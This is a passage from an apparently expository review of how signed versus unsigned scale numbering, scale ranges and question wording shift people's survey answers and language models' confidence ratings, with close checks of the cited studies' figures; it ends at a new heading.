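Later experiments often found smaller effects. *The Effects of Numerical Labels on Response Scales*, a 2001 US Bureau of Labor Statistics paper by Sangster, Willits and colleagues, reported 24 experiments in eight self-administered surveys. Each experiment compared a scale from 1 to 7 with one from −3 to +3, and none used a ladder or other picture.

Seven of the experiments asked students or faculty how desirable their university was as a place to get an education. The signed scale raised the share of answers above the midpoint by 5 to 9 percentage points, compared with 22 points in the Allensbach survey. Five experiments on how well the university prepared students for life gave increases of 7 to 9 points. Most of the increase came from fewer people choosing the middle step, and the share below it changed little. This doesn't fit well with the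 idea that people mainly avoid negative numbers, because the middle step on the signed scale is 0.

Montana farmers and ranchers answered seven questions about whether changes in the cattle industry would harm or benefit them. The signed scale increased the use of the midpoint here, because crop farmers, whom the questions did not concern, tended to choose 0. Sangster and colleagues suggest that 0 expresses "no effect" more clearly than 4 does on a scale from 1 to 7. The ranchers' answers followed the usual pattern, but the effect was statistically significant for only two of the seven questions.

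Four more questions in the Montana survey had a verbal label on every step, and none showed a significant difference between the numberings. Sangster and colleagues infer that the labels cancelled the effect of the numbers. But these questions also covered different topics, so the labels may not be the reason.

The paper describes one reversal, in which students given the signed scale were more likely to say that their degree was taking longer than expected (51% to 39%). But the printed table lists those percentages at the "much shorter" end of the scale, where they would fit the usual pattern, so the reversal is not reliable evidence.

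Sangster and colleagues also review a 1993 British study by O'Muircheartaigh and others, which asked 2,165 people how much more power the Advertising Standards Authority should have. The researchers paired each numbering with each of two bottom labels, "given much less power" and "not given any more power", and expected problems where the words and numbers didn't match. The "much less" label drew about 10% more answers to the midpoint, but changing the numbers had almost no effect. Yet Bottoni and Aizpurua report that O'Muircheartaigh's group did find an upward shift in 1995, when it asked whether television adverts were "much less" or "much more" entertaining than the programmes.

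In a small Slovenian pilot, ratings differed between signed and unsigned scales even though every step had a verbal label. Dobrovoljc, Jerebic and colleagues (2026), in *Primerjava bipolarnih in unipolarnih ocenjevalnih lestvic v študentskih evalvacijah poučevanja*, had 80 students rate teaching from "very poor" to "very good", numbered either 1 to 5 or −2 to +2. For a statement about interesting and clear lectures, 76% of the signed group gave the top mark, compared with 44% of the 1-to-5 group. Nobody in either group used the two lowest steps, so reluctance to choose negative numbers can hardly explain the gap. Students may have read +1 as weaker praise than 4.

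The groups may also have differed to begin with. On a control question that used a 1 to 5 scale for everyone, 59% of the signed group and 44% of the other group gave the top mark, but the difference was not statistically significant. Dobrovoljc and colleagues report medium effects for all four statements, with a Cohen's d (the difference in means divided by the standard deviation) between 0.55 and 0.63. However, calculating d from their means and standard deviations gives 0.59, 0.30, 0.02 and 0.45.

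In the largest recent test, signed numbers made answers more negative, the opposite of the classic result. Bottoni and Aizpurua analysed interviews with 3,345 people in Hungary, Portugal and Great Britain, who answered five questions about the effects of climate change. The 11-step answer scale ran from "extremely negative" to "extremely positive", with either signed or unsigned numbers. When asked about the effects on people in the world, 82% chose a step below the midpoint on the signed scale, compared with 71% on the unsigned one. On the signed scale, the means were lower for all five questions, with a Cohen's d of 0.2 to 0.3, and fewer people chose the midpoint. After adjustment for country, sex, age and education, the average difference was 0.59 of a step, or about 0.06 in probability units.

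Bottoni and Aizpurua suggest that people used the negative numbers to stress how serious climate change is. They could not test this because they had no less serious topic for comparison. Another possibility is that signed numbers move people away from the middle, towards whichever side they already favour. Most people in the earlier studies leaned towards the positive end and moved further up, while most in the climate survey leaned towards the negative end and moved further down.

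The difference matters for probabilities because the symmetry test detects an upward shift but can miss an outward one. If the signed scale moves someone's credences in a statement and its negation from 0.64 and 0.36 to 0.73 and 0.27, the credences still sum to 1, and only comparing them with outcomes can show that the person is overconfident.

### Adding a negative half to the scale

All these experiments changed the numbers on a scale but kept its endpoint labels. Researchers who study judgements of cause and effect have tested a bigger change. They compared a one-sided scale, which starts at "no effect", with a two-sided scale that also covers negative effects.

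Ng, Lee and Lovibond (2023), in *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon*, showed people a machine that had a light and sometimes gave a fictional Mr X an electric shock. Shocks were equally common whether the light was on or off, so the correct answer was that the light had no effect. One group used a slider that ran from "Has no effect on shock" to "Definitely causes shock". The other group's slider started at "Definitely prevents shock" and had "Has no effect" in the middle.

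The researchers coded answers from 0 to 100 on the one-sided scale and from −100 to +100 on the two-sided scale. When shocks occurred in 75% of trials, the mean answer was 56.8 on the one-sided scale and 39.3 on the two-sided scale. When shocks occurred in 50% of trials, the means were 43.0 and 17.0. Both groups gave similar estimates of how often shocks followed the light, so they had apparently learned much the same thing from the trials.

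Ng and colleagues offer three reasons for the gap. The one-sided scale can't record a belief that the light prevents shocks. It also puts the correct answer at an extreme, which people tend to avoid. And someone who answers at random will average 50 on the one-sided scale but 0 on the two-sided one. None of these reasons applies when the 0 to 1 and −1 to +1 scales both run from "certainly false" to "certainly true", because both cover every probability and put even odds in the middle. They would apply when comparing a signed scale with a one-sided scale that runs from "no confidence that this is true" to "complete confidence".

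Explaining in words that an effect can be negative can provide some of the benefit of a scale with negative numbers. *The effects of unidirectional versus bidirectional rating procedures on college students' judgments* (Neunaber and Wasserman, 1986) compared a "control" scale from 0 to 100 with a "prevent-cause" scale from −100 to +100. Students using the signed scale were more sensitive to how strongly their own actions affected an outcome, especially when the actions made it less likely. Telling students using the 0 to 100 scale that their actions might prevent the outcome stopped them from underestimating negative relationships, but their judgements remained less sensitive overall.

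No survey experiment seems to have compared signed and unsigned numbers for the likelihood or truth of a statement. The closest work is in attitude research. Lumen Learning's course material treats "unlikely / likely" as a two-sided scale and describes scoring from −3 to +3. In one family of theories, researchers predict a person's attitude by multiplying the likelihood score for each belief by a score for how good or bad the outcome would be, then adding the products. If someone thinks a very bad outcome (−3) is very unlikely, scoring the belief as −3 gives −3 × −3 = +9, while scoring it as 1 on a 1-to-7 scale gives 1 × −3 = −3.

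Sparks, Hedderley and Shepherd (1991), in *Expectancy‐value models of attitudes*, found that signed scoring of beliefs matched people's attitudes better. Other research at the time had found otherwise, and they concluded that the result depends on what the beliefs are about and which scale people see. The finding concerns how researchers score answers, so it gives little evidence of how people would answer if the question itself had negative numbers. But the arithmetic shows why you have to convert a signed answer to a probability before multiplying it by a payoff.

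### Why vague labels should cause the largest shift

The Allensbach result may be due to a change of meaning or to embarrassment. The change of meaning is more likely to apply to language models, because it requires only familiarity with how people use words and numbers, not a wish to look good.

"Not confident" is ambiguous in the same way as "not at all successful". If people are asked how confident they are that the Danube is longer than the Rhine, they could use "not confident" to mean that they have no idea or that they think the statement is false. The bottom of the scale could therefore mean a probability of either 0.5 or 0, whereas "certainly false" can only mean 0.

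We can use this ambiguity to estimate roughly how large the shift could be. For a credence *p* of at least 0.5 on an 11-step scale coded from 0 to 10, the answer should be 20p − 10 if the bottom means "no idea" and 10p if it means "certainly false". If signed numbers switch someone from the first reading to the second, their answer rises by 10(1 − p).

| Credence | Answer if the bottom means "no idea" | Answer if it means "certainly false" | Shift |
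|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Under the "no idea" reading, the scale has no values for disbelief, so for probabilities below 0.5 the answer stays at 0 and the shift is 10p. The shift should therefore be largest with vague labels and, among those answers, for statements near even odds. If the bottom label is "certainly false", both numberings have the same reading and the shift from this cause should disappear. These figures are upper limits, because not everyone will switch readings.

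The survey evidence for this prediction is mixed. The fully labelled Montana questions fit it, but in the second experiment by Schwarz and colleagues a vaguer label made no difference. Answers to the questions about adverts and climate change shifted even though the two ends of the scale were clear opposites. Tourangeau, Couper and Conrad (2007) varied the numbers on one-sided frequency scales and two-sided favourability scales. According to Bottoni and Aizpurua, negative numbers affected the answers on both.

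Clear labels should remove one cause of the shift but may leave others. "Certainly false" has an advantage over even the clearest label in these surveys, "extremely negative", because it fixes both the direction of the scale and its end point, at a probability of zero. "Extremely negative" fixes only the direction and leaves people to decide how bad "extremely" is. A direct test would be to ask about the same statements with both numberings and both kinds of label, and check whether changing the numbering shifts the answers more with "not confident" than with "certainly false".

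## Experiments that change the scale given to a language model

Negative numbers on a scale change people's answers, and they might also change language models' answers, since models learn from text that people wrote. No published experiment seems to have tested this with probabilities. One recent experiment tested it with ratings of text, and several others changed the range of a scale without adding negative numbers.

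### Signed and unsigned ratings of text

In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five models, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, rate 1,700 news sentences for political leaning, 5,000 film reviews for sentiment and 5,000 online comments for toxicity. Each model rated every text on 16 scales, which varied in length (3, 5, 11 or 21 points), in whether the numbers were signed, and in whether decimals were allowed. The 11-point scales, for example, ran from −5 to +5 or from 0 to 10. The researchers converted every score to a number between 0 and 1 with the linear mapping, then compared pairs of scales that differed in only one respect.

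On average, changing only the sign moved a score by 0.085, while changing the number of points and switching between decimals and whole numbers each moved it by 0.098. Changing the sign also moved 20.3% of texts into a different category when the researchers divided the range into equal thirds.

The figure of 0.085 probably overstates the effect of the sign. The three open models ran at a temperature of 1, which adds a lot of randomness to their answers, and the paper doesn't report how much a score changes when a model rates the same text twice on the same scale. Switching from decimals to whole numbers on a 21-point scale moved scores by 0.078, although rounding alone should move them by only about 0.0125 (a quarter of a step). The whole-number prompts also described the levels between the ends and the middle in words, which may explain part of the gap, and random variation could easily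 explain some of the rest.

Toxicity is the exception, with an effect far too large to be noise. The models put between 47% and 52% of comments in the top third of signed scales that allowed decimals, but only 12% to 22% in the top third of the matching unsigned scales. Jo and colleagues suggest that the models treated 0 as "not toxic" even on the signed scales, although the prompts told them to give the lowest score to a text with no toxicity. A mildly rude comment might then get a 2 on both 11-point scales, which converts to 0.2 on the scale from 0 to 10 and 0.7 on the scale from −5 to +5.

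The human labels record the share of annotators who called a comment toxic, so a comment that everyone finds slightly toxic would get the maximum. The labels put 43% of comments in the top third, but this does not necessarily favour the signed scale.

Sentiment and political leaning, which run between two opposites, received much more stable ratings than toxicity, which runs from none to a lot. Depending on what changed about the scale, 8% to 10% of reviews and 13% to 15% of news sentences switched category, compared with 29% to 40% of comments.

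If the same pattern holds for probabilities, the labels on a signed scale will matter a great deal. "Certainly false" and "certainly true" are opposites, like a terrible review and a glowing one, but confidence runs from none to complete, as toxicity does. Models given a signed scale from "no confidence" to "complete confidence" might therefore use 0 for "no confidence" and ignore the negative half. This is only an inference. Toxicity was the only one-sided quality in the experiment, so something else about the comments may have caused the difference.

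The sign also changed the category of fewer texts on the whole-number scales (16.3%) than on the scales with decimals (24.4%). This fits the suggestion from survey research that verbal labels weaken the effect of the numbers. But the two kinds of scale differed in both their labels and the answers they allowed, so the labels may not be the cause.

A detailed scoring guide barely changed any of these effects. More reasoning helped slightly. In the three open models, the average shift from changing the sign was 0.016 smaller at the highest reasoning setting than at the lowest.

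### Crowding on a few numbers

Most other experiments on scales concern stated confidence. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) gave six models 1,000 questions from the knowledge test MMLU, 1,319 maths problems from GSM8K and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. After each answer, the model had to state its confidence as a whole number. Only the numbers on the scale changed between conditions, and the bottom was always labelled "no confidence at all" and the top "absolute certainty".

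The researchers converted the answers with the linear mapping, so "no confidence at all" became 0. This conversion is questionable for a multiple-choice test, because a model that guesses among four options will be right about a quarter of the time.

On the usual scale from 0 to 100, each model gave only 15 to 28 different numbers out of a possible 101. Each model's three most common numbers made up between 78.2% of its answers (LLaMA-4-Maverick) and 92.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro). Gemini answered 100 for 68.4% of questions, and GPT-5.2 answered 95 for 42.1%. Dai and Wang call this crowding "discretization".

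The numbers the models gave most often were also too high. Gemini was right on 79% of the questions it rated at 100, and GPT-5.2 on 85% of those it rated at 95, so dropping every answer rated below 95 would still leave many wrong ones.

Dai and Wang attribute the crowding to the frequency of round numbers in training text. As evidence, they examined the five most likely tokens at the point where a model writes its confidence. For LLaMA-4-Maverick, multiples of five had 92.4% of the probability on the 0 to 100 scale and 67.3% on a scale from 0 to 20. This is weak evidence about the cause because models produce numbers according to their token probabilities, so a model that often writes round numbers will almost inevitably assign them high probabilities.

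### Is 0 to 20 the best scale?

Dai and Wang's main claim is that a scale from 0 to 20 works better than the usual 0 to 100. They compared five scales on the six models and an older one, Llama-3-8B. The table shows a ratio meant to measure how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, relative to what the model could achieve. A higher ratio is better.

| Model | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–20 | 0–50 | 0–100 |
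|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Average of all seven | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

Every model did best on the 0 to 20 scale, and the advantage over 0 to 100 was statistically significant for every model. The models' accuracy on the questions varied by less than one percentage point between scales, so changing the scale did not make them better at the task. The advantage was 0.03 for GPT-5.2 and 0.07 for LLaMA-4-Maverick at each of three temperature settings.

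This looks convincing, but it depends on how the ratio works. The top half of the ratio is called meta-d′ and comes from signal detection theory, a branch of statistics originally concerned with telling signals from noise. Dai and Wang calculate it in three steps:

1. Choose a cut, such as 0.9, and count every converted answer above it as high confidence.
2. Find *H*, the share of right answers with high confidence, and *F*, the share of wrong answers with high confidence.
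3. Calculate meta-d′ = z(H) − z(F), where z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

If a model has high confidence in 70% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, meta-d′ is 0.524 − (−0.524), or about 1.05. If the two percentages are equal, meta-d′ is 0.

The denominator of the ratio is d′. Psychologists normally use d′ to measure how well a person does the task itself, such as telling a picture with a faint pattern from one without, and then ask whether the person's confidence makes full use of that ability. Dai and Wang instead define d′ with the same formula as meta-d′, applied to the same confidence numbers but with a different cutoff, which they call the model's own decision criterion. They don't say where that cutoff lies.

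This makes the ratio hard to interpret. The method assumes that confidence in right answers and confidence in wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. If so, z(H) − z(F) is the same at every cut, and the ratio should be 1 for every model on every scale. A ratio of 0.82 therefore shows that the answers don't fit the assumption, as expected when most of them are one of three numbers.

The two cutoffs that Dai and Wang name, 0.9 and 0.95, cause a further problem because the number of possible answers above them differs between scales.

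| Scale | Answers above 0.9 | Answers above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0–10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0–20 | 19, 20 | 20 |
| 0–50 | 46 to 50 | 48 to 50 |
| 0–100 | 91 to 100 | 96 to 100 |

In an invented example of this effect, a model gives 100 right answers and 100 wrong answers, and rates them as follows on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Confidence | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 20 |
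| 95 | 30 | 10 |
| 90 | 20 | 30 |
| 80 | 10 | 40 |

When only answers above 0.9 count as high confidence, *H* is 0.7 and *F* is 0.3, so meta-d′ is 1.05. If the same model used a scale from 0 to 10 and wrote 9 wherever it would have written 95, only the 10s would count as high confidence, so *H* would fall to 0.4, *F* to 0.2 and meta-d′ to 0.59. AUROC, which uses the whole order of the answers, would drop only from 0.72 to 0.68, so most of the fall in meta-d′ comes from the cut.

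This may partly explain the poor results on 0 to 5 and 0 to 10. It is less clear that it explains the poor results on 0 to 100, because every multiple of five on that scale has an exact counterpart on 0 to 20. For example, 95 corresponds to 19 and 90 to 18, and each pair falls on the same side of both cuts. Multiples of five made up 94.2% of GPT-5.2's answers on 0 to 100, so converting its answers to 0 to 20 would barely change the result.

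The models must therefore have answered differently on 0 to 20. But a single cut can't show whether they separated right from wrong answers better or just replaced a number they often give with one on the other side of the cut, for example by writing 18 where they would have written 95. The choice of cut also matters a lot, because GPT-5.2's 95s, which are 42.1% of its answers, count as high confidence under the first cut but not the second. Dai and Wang say that they report results for both cuts, but their tables give one value for each model and scale, with no indication of which cut produced it.

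AUROC needs no cut and could settle the question, but the paper gives it only for the 0 to 100 scale. The ECE results also favour 0 to 20, with an improvement from 0.08 to 0.05 for GPT-5.2. However, this advantage depends on how the researchers form the bins. In the usual method, each bin covers an equal part of the scale. An alternative is to put an equal number of answers in each bin. Dai and Wang tried both on MMLU:

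| Model | Bins | ECE on 0–100 | ECE on 0–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Equal width | 0.082 | 0.054 |
| GPT-5.2 | Equal number of answers | 0.051 | 0.048 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | Equal width | 0.115 | 0.082 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | Equal number of answers | 0.078 | 0.075 |

With equal numbers of answers in each bin, the advantage of the shorter scale shrinks to 0.003 for both models.

Some of the paper's figures also contradict each other. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82% of the MMLU questions correctly. It wrote 100 for 66.1% of the questions and was right on 83% of those, so it wrote 100 for about 67% of its right answers and 62% of its wrong ones. Since nothing can rank above 100, even a perfect ordering of the remaining answers would give an AUROC of at most 0.59. The same calculation gives a maximum of about 0.63 for GSM8K and 0.64 for TruthfulQA, but the paper reports an average AUROC of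 0.79.

The paper's figures for entropy, a measure of how spread out the answers are, have a similar problem. Gemini gave one of its three most common answers on 91.5% of the MMLU questions, and its single most common answer on 66.1%. With those percentages, the entropy must be at least 1.2 bits, but the paper gives 0.98. Some of these numbers must be wrong or come from different sets of answers.

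There isn't yet good evidence that a scale of 0 to 20 works better than a scale of 0 to 100. The crowding of answers around certain values is much better supported, because other researchers have found it too. Matta and colleagues saw confidence scores bunch near certainty, and the ratings that Jo and colleagues collected bunched at whole numbers and at the middle of the scale.

### Raising the bottom of the scale

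Dai and Wang tested whether a model treats a scale as a range from no confidence to certainty by keeping the top at 100 and raising the bottom to 20, 40 and 60. If it does, its answers should spread over the remaining range, so an answer of middling confidence on a scale from 60 to 100 should be 80.

Little changed when the scale started at 20, but every model did worse when it started at 60. GPT-5.2's ratio fell from 0.92 to 0.69, and its ECE rose from 0.08 to 0.16. The middle 90% of its answers covered only 7.2% of the available range, about three points out of 40.

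The rise in ECE shows that GPT-5.2 did not simply keep writing 95. On a scale from 60 to 100, 95 converts to 0.875, which would have looked fairly well calibrated because the model was right about 81% of the time. An ECE of 0.16 makes more sense if its answers moved even closer to 100, as Dai and Wang's description of the clustering suggests. The word "confidence" and the familiar number 100 may have influenced the answers more than the label at the bottom of the scale.

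The researchers also tried ranges that people rarely use, such as 0 to 73, 14 to 86 and 3 to 38. On the first two, between 68% and 83% of answers were still multiples of five. On 3 to 38, many answers fell outside the range. The share that missed by more than 5% of the range's width went from 8.6% for GPT-5.2 to 21.2% for Qwen3-30B. One likely reason is that the models sometimes went back to writing percentages, although the paper doesn't report what the out-of-range answers were.

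Even shortening the scale from 0–100 to 0–97 lowered the ratio slightly for every model, by 0.02 for GPT-5.2. Dai and Wang conclude that 100 is an especially strong anchor. This is plausible, but the ratio has the same weaknesses here as in the main comparison.

One of the paper's checks swapped the endpoint labels, so that the lowest number meant certainty and the highest meant no confidence. GPT-5.2's ratio on MMLU fell from 0.94 to 0.91 on the 0 to 100 scale, and from 0.97 to 0.94 on the 0 to 20 scale. If the model followed the new labels, its usual 95 should have become about 5, but the paper gives only the ratios, not the answers. The answers would have been useful evidence about signed scales, since a model has to follow the labels to give a large negative number for a statement it classifies as false.

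### Decimals and other ranges

A model may not give finer answers even when the scale allows them. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (Conde, Grandury and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which GPT-4o estimated the age at which people learn English words. The model tended to give whole numbers even though the prompt allowed decimals, and it still did so after the researchers trained it further on 2,000 human ratings that included decimals.

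When a model's token probabilities are available, Conde and colleagues suggest using them to compute a weighted average of the possible answers. If the answers 3, 4 and 5 have probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, the average is 4.3, which is more informative than the 4 the model would most likely write. The same method could work on a signed scale, but a negative number may take more than one token, so the researcher would have to combine the probability of the minus sign with that of the digit after it.

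In *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs*, Yang, Tsai and Yamada (2024) tested 17 prompts on 11 models, asking for confidence as a percentage, a decimal from 0 to 1 or one of five levels. They conclude that the reliability of the scores depends strongly on how the researcher asks. Their prompts also differed in ways other than the range, so this conclusion is not about the range alone.

Studies also disagree on the best number of steps. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares scales for grading the quality of text across several models and six sets of tasks. The models' grades agreed most closely with people's grades on a scale from 0 to 5, and least closely on a scale from 0 to 10. But in Dai and Wang's experiment, 0 to 5 was the worst scale. Grading someone else's text and judging one's own answer are different tasks, so both results could be right, but neither supports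 a general rule.

### Yes or no compared with a number

A yes/no question is the coarsest possible scale, with only two answers. Researchers can use one to check a signed scale, because the sign of the model's rating should match its yes/no answer. A model that gives a statement +2 on a scale from −5 to +5 should also call the statement true.

Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, found that a model's ratings on a numerical scale can conflict with its yes-or-no answers. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, 210 statements of opinion such as "Abortion should be a legal option." Each model answered as a particular survey respondent, based on a profile with details such as age, education and political views. It rated its support from 0 to 10 in one condition and answered yes or no in another.

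The researchers counted ratings above 5 as support and randomly assigned ratings of exactly 5 to support or opposition. By this measure, the models supported 74.5% of the statements when they gave ratings and 60.7% when they answered yes or no. A bias against the word "yes" can't explain the whole gap, because support was also lower when the models answered with 1 or 0. It was 65.7% when 1 meant support and 58.7% when 0 did.

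A second experiment used 213 news headlines, which the models either rated from 1 (very negative) to 6 (very positive) or sorted into positive and negative. To avoid the associations of "yes" and "no", Lu and colleagues labelled the two categories K and L and swapped their meanings half the time. The share of positive judgements fell from 39.9% with ratings to 24.6% with letters. They found no consistent bias in the models' ratings compared with human ratings of the same headlines, but the two-way judgements were more negative than the human ones. This suggests that the forced choice caused most of the negative bias.

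Another possible explanation for the results on the opinion statements is that the models use the scale like a film rating, where 6 out of 10 is lukewarm, and would answer "no" to the same statement if they had to choose. In that case, both answers are reasonable and the mistake is to treat 5 as the dividing line.

Both readings are a problem for a signed scale. If models lean towards "no" when they have to choose, a yes/no question is a poor check on the sign. If their neutral point is above the middle of the scale, 0 doesn't mean even odds and small positive answers overstate the probability. An explicit zero might fix the second problem by making the neutral point obvious, but Lu and colleagues only used scales that started at zero or a positive number. They also asked about opinions and moods, and the models they used are now old, so the size of the gap may not carry over to factual statements.

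### What might happen on a signed probability scale

These experiments suggest some specific things to look for in a direct test.

Models may keep using the numbers they use most often, even when the scale changes. Replacing a scale from 0 to 100 with one from −100 to +100 changes the meaning of every positive answer below 100. A 95 means 95% on the first scale and 97.5% on the second. If a model writes the same number on both, the conversion makes it look more confident than it was. The effect on the Brier score depends on where the answer lies on the scale. The table assumes that the original percentages are calibrated.

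| Number written on both scales | Probability on 0 to 100 | Probability on −100 to +100 | Added Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| 80 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| 95 | 0.95 | 0.975 | 0.0006 |

The error would be largest for moderate answers. Models that mostly write 90, 95 and 100 would avoid much of it, because the conversion raises high numbers only slightly. Models that are already overconfident would still look a little worse. GPT-5.2 was right on 85% of the answers it rated at 95, a gap of 10 percentage points. Converting those 95s from a signed scale would turn them into 97.5% and widen the gap to 12.5 points, with no change in the model's accuracy.

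This mistake would also be hard to spot. A stray percentage such as 90 is obviously out of range on a scale from 3 to 38, but every percentage is a valid answer on a scale from −100 to +100, and every probability is valid on a scale from −1 to +1. Stray percentages are easier to notice on a scale from −5 to +5, because most fall outside it. Researchers can also introduce the same confusion. One of the prompts in *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) asks for a confidence score from 0 to 100 and then gives 0.85 as an example.

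A second possibility is that models favour answers near +100. Raising the bottom of the scale seems to have moved answers closer to the top, but we can't infer from this what lowering it would do. Models might spread their answers over the longer range, stay near the top or, for false statements, cluster near −100 in the same way. Clustering at both ends would move probabilities towards 0 and 1, which the symmetry test can fail to detect.

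Zero might also attract extra answers. Jo and colleagues' prompts for political leaning told the models to choose the midpoint when the evidence was absent, mixed or unclear, and the models placed between 44% and 67% of the news sentences in the middle third of the scale. This shows how often models can answer near the middle when a prompt gives the midpoint several meanings. It doesn't show that 0 attracts more answers than 5 does on a scale from 0 to 10, because both kinds of scale had the same instruction.

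If a model writes 0 for a statement with a true chance of 0.65, the conversion gives 0.50 and adds 0.15², or about 0.02, to the Brier score for that statement. If such a pile-up affects one statement in five this way, the average score rises by 0.0045. The increase would be far larger if the model also wrote 0 for events that are very common or very rare.

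## Experiments that change the wording of the question

Two prompts with the same scale can ask for different quantities. "How probable is it that this statement is true?" asks for a credence. "How confident are you in this statement?" may ask for one too, but a reader could also take it to mean "How much do you know about this?" or "How firmly would you stand by it?"

### What published prompts ask for

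Tian and colleagues asked for the probability that the model's best guess is correct. One prompt tested in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) makes almost the same request but replaces "probability" with "confidence". Dai and Wang also asked for confidence, and labelled the bottom of the scale "no confidence at all". *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) describes a method that splits a long answer into single claims and has the model rate, from 0 to 10, how confident it is that each claim is true.

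| What the model has to give | Meaning of the lowest number | Can it say "certainly false"? |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that its answer is correct, 0.0 to 1.0 | No chance that the answer is correct | Yes |
| Confidence that its answer is correct, 0.0 to 1.0 | Not stated | Yes, if it reads "confidence" as "probability" |
| Confidence in its answer, with labelled ends | "no confidence at all" | Unclear |
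| Confidence in the truth of a statement, 0 to 10 | "not confident at all whether the statement is true" | No, if it reads the label literally |

"Not confident" can mean either "no idea" or "false", and the word "whether" in the last prompt makes "no idea" the more likely meaning. With that meaning, the scale has no right answer for a statement the model confidently classifies as false, because 10 means absolute confidence that the statement is true.

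A model may well ignore the label and use 0 for "false", which is probably what the researchers intended. If it follows the label, the conversion makes its score much worse. Suppose a model writes 0 for a hundred statements it has no information about, half of which are true. The linear mapping turns every answer into a probability of 0, for a Brier score of 0.50. Converting the answers to a probability of 0.5 would give 0.25.

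The ambiguity matters more when a model rates fixed statements, many of which may be false, than when it rates its own answers, because models don't often give answers they are certain are false.

The results in *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* don't show which way models read the label. For three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the ratings had an ECE between 0.27 and 0.45 on claims from biographies, of which roughly 40% to 50% were true, and between 0.05 and 0.20 on another set, of which 63% to 70% were true. A scale with no clear place for false claims could produce this pattern, but so could overconfidence, which raises the ECE most where many claims are false.

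### One question in seven wordings

Xia's group ran a more systematic test. Eleven models, the largest with 123 billion parameters, answered factual questions from four collections, and a second prompt then asked how sure they were. The researchers wrote seven versions of that second prompt:

| Word in the prompt | Form of the answer |
|---|---|
| "probability" | 0.0 to 1.0 |
| "probability" | 0% to 100% |
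| "probability" | 0 to 10 |
| "confidence" | 0.0 to 1.0 |
| "certainty" | 0 to 10 |
| "how likely" | One of 13 phrases, from "Almost No Chance" to "Almost Certain" |
| "how likely" | The same 13 phrases as lettered options |

Only the comparison between "probability" and "confidence", both on a scale from 0.0 to 1.0, isolates the choice of word. The "certainty" prompt mixes two words, with a request for the certainty followed by an instruction to give only "the confidence". The paper also describes this prompt's range as 0 to 1, but the range in the printed prompt is 0 to 10.

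To measure how much the wording mattered, Xia and colleagues took the standard deviation of the confidences that a model gave for the same question under different prompts. They averaged this over questions and subtracted it from 1 to get a score they call robustness, where 1 means no change. Robustness was 0.913 when they varied the confidence prompt and 0.986 when they varied only the instruction for answering, for example from "Answer the question as short as possible" to "Answer the question with minimal words".

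The typical spread was 0.087 across the confidence prompts and 0.014 across the answer prompts. The second figure is low partly because the researchers compared only answers with the same meaning, so the model saw nearly the same text each time it gave a confidence.

A spread of 0.087 matters about as much as the shift in the Allensbach survey. If the average answer across the seven wordings equalled the true chance for every question, picking one wording at random would add at least 0.087², or about 0.008, to the Brier score.

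The choice between "probability" and "confidence" may account for little of this. Prompts that changed the range or the word produced confidences that correlated more closely with each other than with those from the 13 phrases. But a constant shift doesn't affect correlation, so if a model always wrote 0.1 less for "confidence" than for "probability", the two sets of numbers would still correlate perfectly. Models with up to 32 billion parameters were the least consistent, especially with the lettered phrases.

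Converting phrases into numbers also causes some of the disagreement. The researchers used a fixed table in which "Unlikely" is 0.20, "Likely" is 0.70 and "Almost Certain" is 0.95. A model that writes 1.0 when asked for a number therefore drops to 0.95 or below when it has to choose a phrase. The table also fails the symmetry test. A model that calls a statement "Likely" and its negation "Unlikely" seems consistent, but its probabilities add up to 0.90 instead of 1.

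An average can hide large swings in confidence on a single question. One question asked which element has the symbol Ti, is named after figures from Greek mythology and has an atomic weight of 22. The 123-billion-parameter Mistral model gave equivalent answers under all ten answer prompts, but its stated confidence was 1.00 under five of them and 0.00 under the other five. The question contains a mistake, since 22 is titanium's atomic number, not its atomic weight. Perhaps the model detected the mistake under only some of the prompts.

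### Why a steady number can still be a bad one

A wording that always produces the same number would get a perfect robustness score, so Xia and colleagues added a measure called sensitivity. They sampled ten answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and compared the average difference in confidence between answers from different groups with the average difference between answers in the same group. If the model's confidence depends on the answer's meaning, the difference should be larger between answers from different groups.

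For stated confidence, sensitivity was only 0.03 to 0.08 on the four question sets, meaning that the models gave almost the same number whichever answer they had just produced. Their ECE ranged from 0.15 on science questions to 0.61 on questions about less well-known subjects. Matta and colleagues similarly found that confidences hardly move because they bunch together.

High sensitivity doesn't guarantee accurate confidence either, because the measure ignores which answer is right. When asked what type of lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model answered "Convex" in some samples and "Concave" in others. It gave convex, the wrong answer, a confidence of 1.00 and concave, the right answer, a confidence of 0.00, yet its sensitivity on this question was 1.00, the highest possible score.

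Robustness and sensitivity can therefore show that a wording changed the numbers, but not that it improved them.

### Truth and defensibility

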